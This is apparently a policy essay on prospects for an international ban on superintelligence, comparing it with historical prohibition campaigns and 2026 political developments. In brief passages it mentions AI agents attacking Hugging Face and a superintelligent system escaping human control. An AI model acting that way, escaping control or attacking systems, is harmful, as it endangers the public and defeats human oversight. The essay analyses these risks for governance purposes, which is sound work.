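Some supporters of a ban think that self-protection would be motive enough for any government that understood the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that such a government would have no reason to race, since its leaders do not want to die, and would gladly help to enforce a treaty. The supplement compares this to North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has never used them on its enemies. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a ban on superintelligence must stop anyone from building it, and North Korea has only refrained from using weapons it had already built.

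The supplement also concedes that a government might be reckless enough to pursue AI if it thought AI had a 95 percent chance of bringing it great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

A simple model shows how much depends on these odds. Suppose a government expects superintelligence to bring its country a gain *G*, unless control fails. It puts the probability of failure at *p* and the loss from the resulting catastrophe at *L*. If no rival would build the system, going ahead looks worthwhile when

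(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*.

At *p* = 5 percent, this holds unless the government considers the catastrophe at least nineteen times as bad as the gain is good. Most people would consider extinction much worse than that, so a lone government that thought clearly would probably hold back.

Now add a rival that will build the system with probability *q* if the government holds back. The rival runs the same risk *p*, and if it succeeds, the government suffers a loss *H* from living under its dominance. Holding back no longer reliably prevents the catastrophe, because the rival may cause it. Going ahead now looks worthwhile when

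(1 − *p*)(*G* + *qH*) > (1 − *q*)*pL*.

As *q* approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and the government goes ahead however terrible it thinks the catastrophe would be. If *H* equals *G*, a government that sees a 50 percent risk of catastrophe but is 90 percent sure its rival will build anyway faces the same nineteen-to-one test as one that sees a 5 percent risk and has no rival.

The model favors going ahead because it assumes that building first stops the rival and that racing does not itself raise the risk. Even so, in the model, fear of the technology can restrain a government only if the government also trusts others to stop or thinks disaster is almost certain. The supplement takes the second view and calls building superintelligence global suicide. Other people who are very worried give lower odds. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI behave as its developers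 intend, put the chance that AI kills all of humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Inc. Russia. Even a risk that high is not close enough to certainty for fear alone to end a race. Some leaders also focus mainly on the benefits of winning. Donald Trump wrote in mid-September that whoever wins at AI wins, according to Berliner Zeitung.

The supplement argues that powerful states could deter governments that remain unpersuaded. If the United States, China, Russia and other major states made clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival, even a leader who disagreed would probably not risk it. The supplement cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent. Only the strongest states would then need to be persuaded by fear, since they could coerce the others, as Nadelmann's condition about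 dominant states would suggest.

Self-interest can lead a country to favor a ban even if it doesn't fear losing control of superintelligence. A country that expects to lose the race would rather nobody won, just as Britain wanted to abolish the privateers that American war plans relied on. But the country that expects to win has the opposite interest, and if it is powerful, Efrat's theory predicts no agreement.

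### Consent, dignity and the concentration of power

Moral conviction might persuade people who are not persuaded by these calculations. One argument is that developers are exposing billions of people to a risk they never consented to. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused the industry of risking lives for the sake of the technology. Pope Leo XIV raised a related concern in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical, or letter of papal teaching. Opus Dei's *“Magnifica Humanitas,” Pope Leo XIV’s first encyclical* (2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that while some compete over the future of new technologies, most people are "watching and waiting". Public consent could in principle answer the objection, and the Future of Life Institute's condition of public buy-in allows for that.

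Leo's argument from human dignity goes further. Piro recounts in *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’* that the letter opens with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city where God and humanity live together. On this view, building even a perfectly controllable superintelligence might be wrong if it left people with no meaningful work or decisions of their own. Dignity therefore offers the clearest moral ground for a permanent ban, but is the hardest of these ideas to define in law.

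The encyclical also attacks the power of large technology companies. According to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026), Leo warned that AI could widen inequality and weaken democracy. Inc. Russia adds that he worries private firms richer and more influential than many governments are deciding the technology's course by themselves. This is a good reason to take those decisions away from private firms but a weaker reason for a ban, because public ownership or shared international control would also address the concern. A ban that exempted one government's own project could concentrate power further.

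Religious leaders have so far mostly asked for limits rather than a ban on superintelligence. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reports that Leo wants governments to move towards banning weapons that select and attack people without human control. Leo also said that people must reject some uses of AI when necessary, and that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control. That comes close to an argument against superintelligence, but he has also said that AI can benefit humanity. Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI, compared its warnings to the popes' long campaign for nuclear disarmament. That campaign has helped to stigmatize nuclear weapons but has not persuaded the states that hold them to give them up.

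The concern extends beyond the Catholic Church. Mint's *AI has a god problem* describes a policy statement from the National Association of Evangelicals, a Presbyterian summit in August and a Baptist pastor in South Carolina who told his congregation that "AI wants to be God". In India, ABP Live's opinion article *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* draws on Hindu teaching to call for an interfaith alliance on AI.

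These are possible moral entrepreneurs, and in the United States they could reach voters who would never read a paper on AI safety. They have much less access to the Chinese government, whose ruling party is officially atheist. A ban based mainly on moral conviction would need converts in both Beijing and Washington. British warships pressured Brazil into ending slave imports before most of its leaders opposed slavery itself, but no navy could force China or the United States to give up superintelligence.

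## The stage a superintelligence ban has reached and the time earlier bans took

By December 2026 the campaign for a ban on superintelligence had supporters in the US Congress, the British Parliament and AI companies. Neither legislature had passed a ban, and governments had not opened treaty talks on one. This places the campaign in the second stage of Nadelmann's scheme, in which moral entrepreneurs recast an accepted activity as an evil. It has also begun the third, in which they press all states to outlaw the activity. Much of the first stage also persists, because the US government still sponsors the technology, much as European monarchs once sponsored privateers.

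### Petitions, bills and speeches

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement drew an unusual mix of signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Signing required little of them, however, and the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

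The American bill would require more. Its supporters include some people whose work it would restrict, among them a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November the Democrats won both houses, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

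That result gives the bill only limited help. Unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Under present rules, they would need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Unless Republicans vote for it or the president changes his mind, a ban is very unlikely to become American law before his term ends in January 2029.

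Democrats also have rival plans. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, one with a Republican co-sponsor. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced AI and block dangerous models. The bills would regulate AI development without banning it, so a legislator worried about AI can now support one of them instead of a ban. Sanders still wants the ban, and in a Senate speech on 2 December he called AI a national emergency and demanded both a pause and a prohibition (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*).

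In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private member's bills like Sobel's seldom become law. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, and the bill is unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A British ban would matter more than Britain's size suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though the company could move the work abroad.

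Heads of government discussed the subject at the United Nations in September. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries that issued a joint declaration calling for people to keep control of AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls.

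Two months later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres went further and asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But the summit was meant to find shared principles that countries could adapt to their own systems, not to write a treaty or binding rules, as Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* explains. Guterres said the aim was not to stop innovation. He leaves office at the end of December and can only recommend the subject to his successor.

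These leaders are asking for human control, which is a different norm from prohibition. A company that believed it could control a superintelligent system could accept the 22-country declaration in full and go on building one. Participants in Barbados also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries more computing power. Such pools would be far too small to train a frontier model, so they could exist alongside a ban. But countries that feel shut out of AI may see a global limit on compute as another way of keeping them out.

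French President Emmanuel Macron made the strongest proposal at the summit. He said companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Governments outside the United States and China could use this pressure even though they have no frontier developers of their own.

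### The sponsors of AI

Nadelmann expected open government sponsorship to become disreputable during the second stage, but that has not happened with AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," as Common Dreams reported. He was probably not endorsing machines that surpass all humans, since he uses the word for AI in general and has told officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". His usage is still awkward for campaigners, because they are trying to stigmatize a word that the American government now uses as praise.

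His opposition to international limits is much clearer. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States opposed any global regulation that might restrain the technology and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine. At home, his Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models, according to The Standard.

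The administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which The Brussels Times describes as focused mainly on self-regulation. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire the auditors. Hashim and colleagues also say that a Senate proposal to require approval before a model's release would, in effect, formalize what the administration already does. The administration therefore supervises the companies more closely than its speeches suggest, while treating their success as a national goal.

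The companies are divided. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wanted shared standards so that careful developers would not fall behind. West Indian planters had a similar motive for opposing the foreign slave trade after 1807. Also on 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that his company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The leaders of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead as fast as possible.

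Meta has named its research division Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, who runs it, wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving", warned that people could lose control of it, and asked the industry to stop assuming it was inevitable. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, who pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow down or asked any government to make him do so.

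### Beijing's position

China's leaders have accepted the principle of human control over AI. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But they distrust American warnings about AI. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that after Amodei published an essay in September calling for a slower pace, a foreign ministry spokesman said "fearmongering" and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. China suspects, with some reason, that American companies might cite safety to justify keeping chips from it.

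China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington the same month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said on 10 November that officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

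The Shenzhen meeting produced one substantive result. Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider agreement on "minimum guardrails". But the next day, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described only the military understanding and said it would not affect competition between the two countries. Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

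Such agreements can build the contacts a later treaty would need. They also let both governments show concern without restricting any training runs. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Signs that would mark a fourth stage

The fourth stage begins when criminal laws and police action spread through much of the world under common rules. The clearest sign of this would be a criminal ban on superintelligence development in the United States or China, with inspectors and a budget. A conference with a mandate to negotiate a binding text would also be a sign, because states would have to agree on a definition of superintelligence and a compute threshold. More signatures and declarations would not be evidence that the stage had begun.

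A ban in a smaller country could still start the process. Belgium outlawed cluster munitions in 2006, two years before the treaty banning them. But the spread of laws also depends on the ability to enforce them. According to a UN official cited by Mediafax, rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. If most of the world signed a treaty next year, many low-income countries would be largely unable to enforce it. That would matter less at first than it does for drugs, because few countries can now train a frontier model.

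### How long earlier campaigns took

The table compares earlier bans using the same two intervals. The first runs from when an organization begins a sustained effort against the activity until states sign a binding treaty, open to countries in general, that forbids the activity or requires them to reduce it. The second runs from that signing until nine in ten United Nations members have joined the treaty or one that replaced it.

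| Activity | Campaign starts | First major treaty | Years to treaty | Further years to near-universal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | 1787, London committee | 1890, Brussels Act | 103 | Never under one treaty |
| Drugs | 1874, British anti-opium society | 1912, Hague convention | 38 | At most 93 (by 2005) |
| Aircraft hijacking | 1968, airline pilots and the UN aviation agency | 1970, Hague convention | 2 | About 30 |
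| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, American environmentalists | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 | About 12 |
| Landmines | 1992, international coalition | 1997, Ottawa treaty | 5 | Never (about 85 percent at its peak) |
| Cluster munitions | 2003, international coalition | 2008, Convention on Cluster Munitions | 5 | Never (under 60 percent) |

Some of these numbers exaggerate the delay. Britain had its first treaties allowing searches of Spanish and Portuguese slave ships by 1817, thirty years after the campaign began, and the Atlantic trade had ended before the Brussels Act. The drug treaties took so long to reach almost universal membership partly because the number of countries more than tripled after 1945. The hijacking and ozone figures in the last column are based on approximate counts of members around 2000.

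In another way the table is too optimistic, since it includes only campaigns that won a treaty. It omits, for example, the campaign that a coalition launched in 2013 against autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control. Thirteen years later, ministers at a forum in New York were still calling for treaty negotiations to begin, according to Aguirre's institute. The ozone campaign took the same amount of time to get a treaty signed.

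### What made the fast treaties fast

Hijacking threatened the airlines and citizens of almost every country, and hardly any government earned money from it. In September 1970 Palestinian hijackers took several airliners and blew up three on an airstrip in Jordan. Three months later, governments signed a convention that required them to prosecute or extradite hijackers.

The ozone campaign moved slowly until British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and substitutes were in development. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986. The protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join, as Macron wants to do with AI companies, and gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply.

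*The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* (Rutherford, 1999) compares the landmine campaign with the Hague peace conference of 1899, which agreed on three weapons bans in about ten weeks. The Hague conference and the landmine conference both allowed majority voting, so one unwilling state could not block the text, and both produced short, simple prohibitions with little or no verification. At the existing UN disarmament conferences, where decisions need everyone's consent, talks could go on for decades. Canada and other willing countries left those talks in 1996, and 122 states signed a landmine treaty in December 1997. The United States stayed out after the other delegations refused its requests for an exception for Korea, a later start and a right to withdraw in emergencies.

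Rutherford points out that most countries that signed the landmine ban gave up nothing they needed for their defense. He concedes that cheating on a landmine ban would not seriously threaten another country, whereas an undetected breach of a nuclear or biological ban could. Superintelligence is like nuclear and biological weapons in this respect, because a single secret project might be enough to seriously threaten other countries. A government would want good verification before it gave up its own work, and treaties with verification have taken longer. Ireland proposed limits on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and states signed a treaty ten years later. Negotiators spent about twelve years on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

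The Hague bans of 1899 also show a drawback of agreeing bans quickly. One of them forbade projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. Germany signed it, then released chlorine at Ypres in 1915 from cylinders, which were not projectiles. At the conference, the American delegation had objected that the ban on expanding bullets was too detailed to cover bullets not yet invented. A European delegate replied that it was best to leave future inventions alone. A treaty on superintelligence could not do so, because superintelligence has not yet been invented.

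The proposed ban shares some features with the fast cases. Few companies can train frontier models, and alarming incidents have already sped up the campaign. Within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, legislators had introduced bills in London and Washington, and 22 countries had adopted a declaration. But the countries where the developers are based would have to give up something they value highly. If a coalition of willing states went ahead without them, as Canada's did, it could probably get a treaty within a few years, but the treaty would cover almost none of the work it was meant to stop.

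### Forecasts of when AI will get there

The campaign for a ban on superintelligence could be dated from 2023, when Miotti drafted his treaty, or from the public statement of October 2025. At the pace of the landmine campaign, a treaty would follow in 2028 counting from the earlier start, or at the end of 2030 counting from the later one. At the ozone pace it would come in 2036 or 2038, and at the drug pace in the early 2060s. At the hijacking pace of two years, it would already have come counting from the earlier start, or would come in late 2027 counting from the later one.

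The nearest of the prominent dates is March 2028, by which OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI also claimed there to have reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that, under human direction, completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A company raising money has reasons to sound close to success, so the 2028 date is better evidence of what OpenAI is attempting than of what will happen.

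Independent forecasters predict other events. In late July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", meaning a single system that passes a fixed set of tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. The forecast was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must also pass a harder conversation test and assemble a model car with a robot. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), asked about AI that is better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much higher bar. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters, assuming such AI arrives this century. The institute has also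 said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenarios of rapid AI progress, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated that this length doubles every four to four and a half months. METR, which developed the measure, put it at 16 hours or more for an Anthropic model in March 2026. If the doubling continued, the length would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in mid-2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in the second half of 2028. This extrapolation is rough, because METR considers its readings above 16 hours unreliable and its tasks are neater than most real jobs.

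None of these events is the arrival of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want a ban in force before AI can automate AI research, so OpenAI's target is the closest match to their deadline. If OpenAI meets it, a treaty at the landmine pace would come too late counting from the 2025 start, and barely in time, if at all, counting from 2023. A treaty at the landmine pace would come before the later Metaculus date, but one at the ozone pace would not. Both would come before the Forecasting Research Institute's dates. A campaign as slow as the one against drugs would miss all of the forecast dates.

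American politics makes the early dates even harder to meet. If Trump keeps his position, the United States will not join a binding ban before January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target. Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" to act, but at current levels of support in Congress, that is too little time to pass a law over a veto.

### Buying time with a halt

A temporary halt could in principle cover the 33 months between OpenAI's target of March 2028 and a treaty at the end of 2030. Anthropic's six-week delay would cover about 4 percent of that gap, even if every other developer copied it.

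The halt would usually have to last longer than the gap, because some progress continues while training stops. Suppose researchers keep improving methods and chips at a fraction *r* of the normal pace. A halt of length *h* then delays the dangerous system by only

(1 − *r*)*h*.

If half the usual progress continues during a halt, the halt must last five and a half years to make up a gap of 33 months. Limits on research, which the MIRI draft includes, would reduce the share of progress that continues (*r*), but they are much harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs.

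Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months, while a joint halt with China would gain a couple of years. A joint halt could cover most of the gap if it began before the dangerous system existed and also held back research. The two countries' leaders could order it without waiting for a hundred other governments to ratify a treaty.

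Governments that agreed to a temporary halt would still have to trust each other's compliance and give up the same advantages as under a treaty. Agreeing on this would settle much of what a treaty between them requires. The 1982 suspension of whaling outlasted its original purpose, so a government that hopes to develop superintelligence one day might refuse even a short halt for fear that it would last.

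## What makes a prohibited activity possible to suppress

If governments adopted a treaty on superintelligence in time, they would still have to stop the training it prohibited. Nadelmann thought that even committed governments with ample resources could fail to suppress an activity that was hard to police.

### The four conditions

Nadelmann argued that an activity is easier to suppress when it needs scarce resources or expertise, when it is hard to conceal, when victims will report it, and when demand for it is weak or easily redirected to substitutes. The more of these conditions hold, the better the chance of suppression.

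An activity is easier to suppress when it depends on a rare material or skill, because the police can concentrate on the few people who supply it. Drug production seldom depends on either. *Why Does The International Drug-Control System Fail?* (Ekici, 2016) explains that people can grow cannabis in an attic with no training and make amphetamines with simple heating and distilling equipment. When governments restrict one chemical ingredient, the larger networks hire chemists to work from another.

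The better an activity is concealed, the more effort it takes to find each offender. Victims reduce that effort by telling the police that a crime has happened and often who did it. When buyer and seller both want the deal, the police have to find the evidence themselves, through informants, undercover purchases and searches. Corruption makes this harder. Ekici notes that police in corrupt states struggle to find informants.

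The effect of enforcement on sellers depends on how much buyers cut back when the price rises. Suppose enforcement raises the price of a banned good by 10 percent. If buyers purchase 20 percent less, sellers' revenue falls by 12 percent. If they purchase only 3 percent less, revenue rises by almost 7 percent, and the remaining sellers have more money for bribes and hiding places. Buyers cut back more when they have a lawful substitute.

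New technology can change any of these conditions. Steam warships could chase pirates in a calm or against the wind. Ordinary inkjet and laser printers made counterfeiting easier because forgers no longer needed an engraver and a press. By the mid-2010s, forgers used these printers for more than half of the forged dollars seized in the United States, up from under 1 percent in 1995. Manufacturers now build copiers that detect a pattern of small circles on many banknotes and block copying. Makers of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, don't need poppies, so they have no crop to hide.

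The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until 1995, saw a similar problem with weapons of mass destruction. The basic technologies behind these weapons date from the two world wars, and modern technology and trade can make them much more widely available. An activity's scores on the four conditions therefore apply only to a particular period.

The table scores four older activities and, provisionally, the training of frontier AI. "Favorable" means favorable to suppression.

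| Activity | Scarce resources or expertise | Hard to conceal | Victims report it | Weak or divertible demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piracy | Mixed: raiders need a crew and a safe harbor, but a small boat is enough near a busy shipping lane. | Favorable: the attack happens in the open, and the raiders must bring their loot or captives ashore. | Favorable: crews, shipowners and insurers all want the raiders caught. | Favorable: people who buy stolen cargo can get the same goods lawfully. |
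| Atlantic slave trade | Mixed: traders needed ocean-going ships and capital, but many merchant ports had both. | Mixed: a search quickly exposed a slave ship, but a foreign flag could prevent the search. | Mixed: captives could rarely report the crime, but sailors, consuls and missionaries sometimes did. | Unfavorable: planters in Cuba and Brazil kept buying while slavery was lawful there. |
| Currency counterfeiting | Favorable: good forgeries need special paper, inks and skill, although cheap printers can make poor ones. | Mixed: a press fits in a cellar, but forgers must pass the notes to people who may check them. | Favorable: shops and banks lose money on forged notes and tell the police. | Favorable: most people who accept a forged note do so by mistake. |
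| Drug trafficking | Unfavorable: many drugs need only common plants or chemicals and little skill. | Unfavorable: crops are visible, but smugglers can easily hide the finished drug in ordinary cargo. | Unfavorable: buyers and sellers both want the deal to stay secret. | Unfavorable: many users keep buying when prices rise, or switch to another banned drug. |
| Frontier AI training (provisional) | Favorable: a frontier run needs thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make. | Favorable for now: the largest data centers are huge and use as much power as a city. | Unfavorable: training has no identifiable victim before harm occurs, although employees may report it. | Unfavorable: companies and governments badly want more capable systems. |

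### Cases with mixed scores

Piracy and counterfeiting score well on Nadelmann's conditions and are now rare in most of the world, while drug trafficking scores badly and is common. This fits his account, but it can't show which condition matters most, because each activity scores well on nearly all the conditions or badly on nearly all of them. Activities with mixed scores are more informative on that question.

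Strong demand doesn't always defeat a ban. It delayed the end of the Atlantic slave trade for decades, but the trade ended once Britain used force and the importing countries began to enforce their own laws. Substitute labor also helped. Planters in Cuba brought in about 125,000 Chinese contract laborers between 1847 and 1874, often under brutal conditions.

Modern human trafficking arouses at least as much moral condemnation as the slave trade did, yet bans have worked less well against it. *The Global Prohibition Regime Against Trafficking in Persons* describes prohibition regimes as "notably ineffective" against activities with trafficking's characteristics, and predicts only modest success for the foreseeable future. Unlike a slave trader, a trafficker doesn't need an ocean-going ship and can hide a victim in a private house. Victims may also stay silent because they fear deportation.

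Nadelmann named the unauthorized development of atomic, biological and chemical weapons as a likely future target of prohibition. Chemical weapons have since been a useful test of his conditions. Tucker (2010) notes that the materials and expertise to make them are easier to obtain than those for nuclear or biological weapons. Many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, which also makes concealment easier. Even so, Tucker reports that the number of countries with chemical weapons fell from nearly twenty in the 1980s to about six in 2010, and he credits the decline to effective implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

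Weak demand probably also helped. Protective suits and masks had made chemical weapons less useful against a modern army, and governments had other ways to fight. Frontier AI is the opposite case, because its inputs are scarce and demand for it is strong. Nuclear weapons are closer to frontier AI in this respect. Only nine countries have them, but none of the nine has been willing to give them up under the treaties.

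### Crops that everyone can see

Drug crops do not fit the concealment condition well. Satellites can find poppy and coca fields, and the United Nations regularly publishes surveys based on their images. Yet Ekici reports that the area under poppy in Afghanistan grew from 64,000 hectares in 1998 to 224,000 in 2014, and that the authorities destroyed only about 1 percent of the fields that year. The United States spent more than $6 billion fighting drugs there between 2001 and 2014.

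Finding Afghanistan's poppy fields was of little use because few people in power were willing or able to destroy them. Warlords who controlled much of the drug trade were allies of the American forces, whose commanders relied on them for intelligence and did not want to antagonize them. The Taliban controlled other growing areas. Officials took bribes to protect the larger growers, so eradication mostly hurt poor farmers, who could plant another field the next year.

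Later events support this explanation. The Taliban returned to power in 2021 and banned poppy growing in April 2022. UN surveys found that the crop shrank by about 95 percent in a year, from 233,000 hectares to under 11,000. Satellites could detect the fields equally well before and after the ban. The crop shrank because the government controlled the land and, at least for a time, was willing to impose heavy losses on farmers.

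Suppressing a crop in one country can also move it to another. Ekici describes how Colombia's production of coca base, which traffickers make into cocaine, fell from 988 tonnes in 2005 to 358 tonnes in 2013, while coca growing in Peru and Bolivia increased. He expected the growers to return to Colombia when the campaign there ended, and they did. UN surveys put the country's coca fields at about 48,000 hectares in 2013 and a record 253,000 in 2023. After the Taliban ban, Myanmar replaced Afghanistan as the largest source of opium.

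Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter find in *Change is Possible* that the international drug control regime has focused almost entirely on supply since it began. Attacking supply does little to reduce the demand that leads growers to plant elsewhere.

Large AI data centers are in some ways easier targets than poppy fields. Most are in countries whose governments firmly control their territory, and a developer can't rebuild one elsewhere in a single season. If the American and Chinese governments wanted to close them, no warlord could prevent it. But both governments want the industry to grow, so being able to see the data centers would achieve as little by itself as seeing the poppy fields did in Afghanistan. Satellite images also reveal less about a data center than about a poppy field, because the building is lawful and the images don't show what the chips inside are computing.

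### Bans that last without working

Nadelmann's four conditions explain how much an activity declines under a ban, not how long the ban remains law. The drug regime meets none of them, yet it has lasted for decades.

According to Ekici, the Single Convention of 1961 aimed to eliminate opium production within 15 years and cocaine and cannabis within 25. He estimates that the number of drug users grew 37 percent between 1998 and 2013, while the world population grew about 20 percent. Yet Sweenie found that 184 countries still belonged to the convention in 2014.

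The growth in drug use doesn't prove that the ban has no effect, because use might have grown faster without it. Alcohol and tobacco, which are legal in most countries, have far more users. But the ban is clearly a long way from suppressing drug use, and people who disagree about drug policy accept this. Nadelmann, who founded the Drug Policy Alliance to campaign against the war on drugs, called for a new regime that would aim to reduce harm instead of pursuing "a drug-free world" (Nadelmann 2002). Ekici, who represented Turkey at many international drug meetings, wants stronger enforcement. He blames corruption and half-hearted governments more than the nature of the trade, although his account of cannabis and amphetamines suggests that the nature of the trade matters too.

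Since the mid-1980s, governments have made banks watch for criminal money, under rules that have become increasingly global and intrusive. But *Money Laundering* (Levi and Reuter, 2006) found that the limited data weakly suggested the rules had no major effect in suppressing crime. The rules do help investigators, which gives governments a reason to keep them.

*The Political Economy of International Prohibition Regimes* (2021) offers a broader explanation for why the rules on drugs and small arms are stable, based on the incentives governments face when they negotiate with one another rather than on the results of their policies. On this view, a government might keep a disappointing treaty because a new one would be hard to negotiate.

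The ban on piracy counts as a success even though pirates still rob some ships each year. A ban on superintelligence could also persist while someone continued the work in secret, but one secret project could be enough to defeat its purpose. The ban might even make such a project more dangerous, since law-abiding developers would have stopped and could not easily catch up.

### Employees in place of victims

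Training a dangerous model would have no identifiable victim until the model did harm. Hugging Face became a victim of the July 2026 break-in only once the agents had attacked. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, a report from its victims might come too late to help.

Employees could partly fill this gap. Training a frontier model takes a large staff of researchers and engineers, and some of them would know that the work was illegal. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their shares for criticizing the company, and OpenAI then dropped the practice. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers at AI companies. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of frontier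 developers who report catastrophic risks.

These protections were written for lawful companies in an open society, where unhappy staff can resign and speak to journalists. Disclosure can be much harder inside a secret state project, as the Soviet biological weapons program shows. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Many people knew something about it, but strict secrecy and fear of the security services kept almost all of them quiet. Western governments learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

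Under a ban, the people most likely to report a secret project would be the least likely to join it. The project would recruit people who didn't share the worries of the AI employees who signed the July 2026 statement. Owning shares in the company would give staff another reason to keep quiet. If AI systems took over more of the research, as OpenAI plans, the project would need fewer people, so there would be fewer who could report it. Large rewards and safe asylum could encourage the remaining staff to come forward, but a government would be unwise to rely on whistleblowers alone for warning.

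### Whether demand for AI can be diverted

Substitutes could meet some of the demand for frontier AI. A company that wants help writing software or answering customers doesn't necessarily need superintelligence. If existing models stayed in use, as the MIRI draft allows, fewer customers would have a reason to break the ban.

Demand for an advantage over rivals is harder to divert. A government that fears falling behind won't accept today's models as a substitute for superintelligence unless it trusts its rivals to do the same.

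## Computing power as the scarce resource

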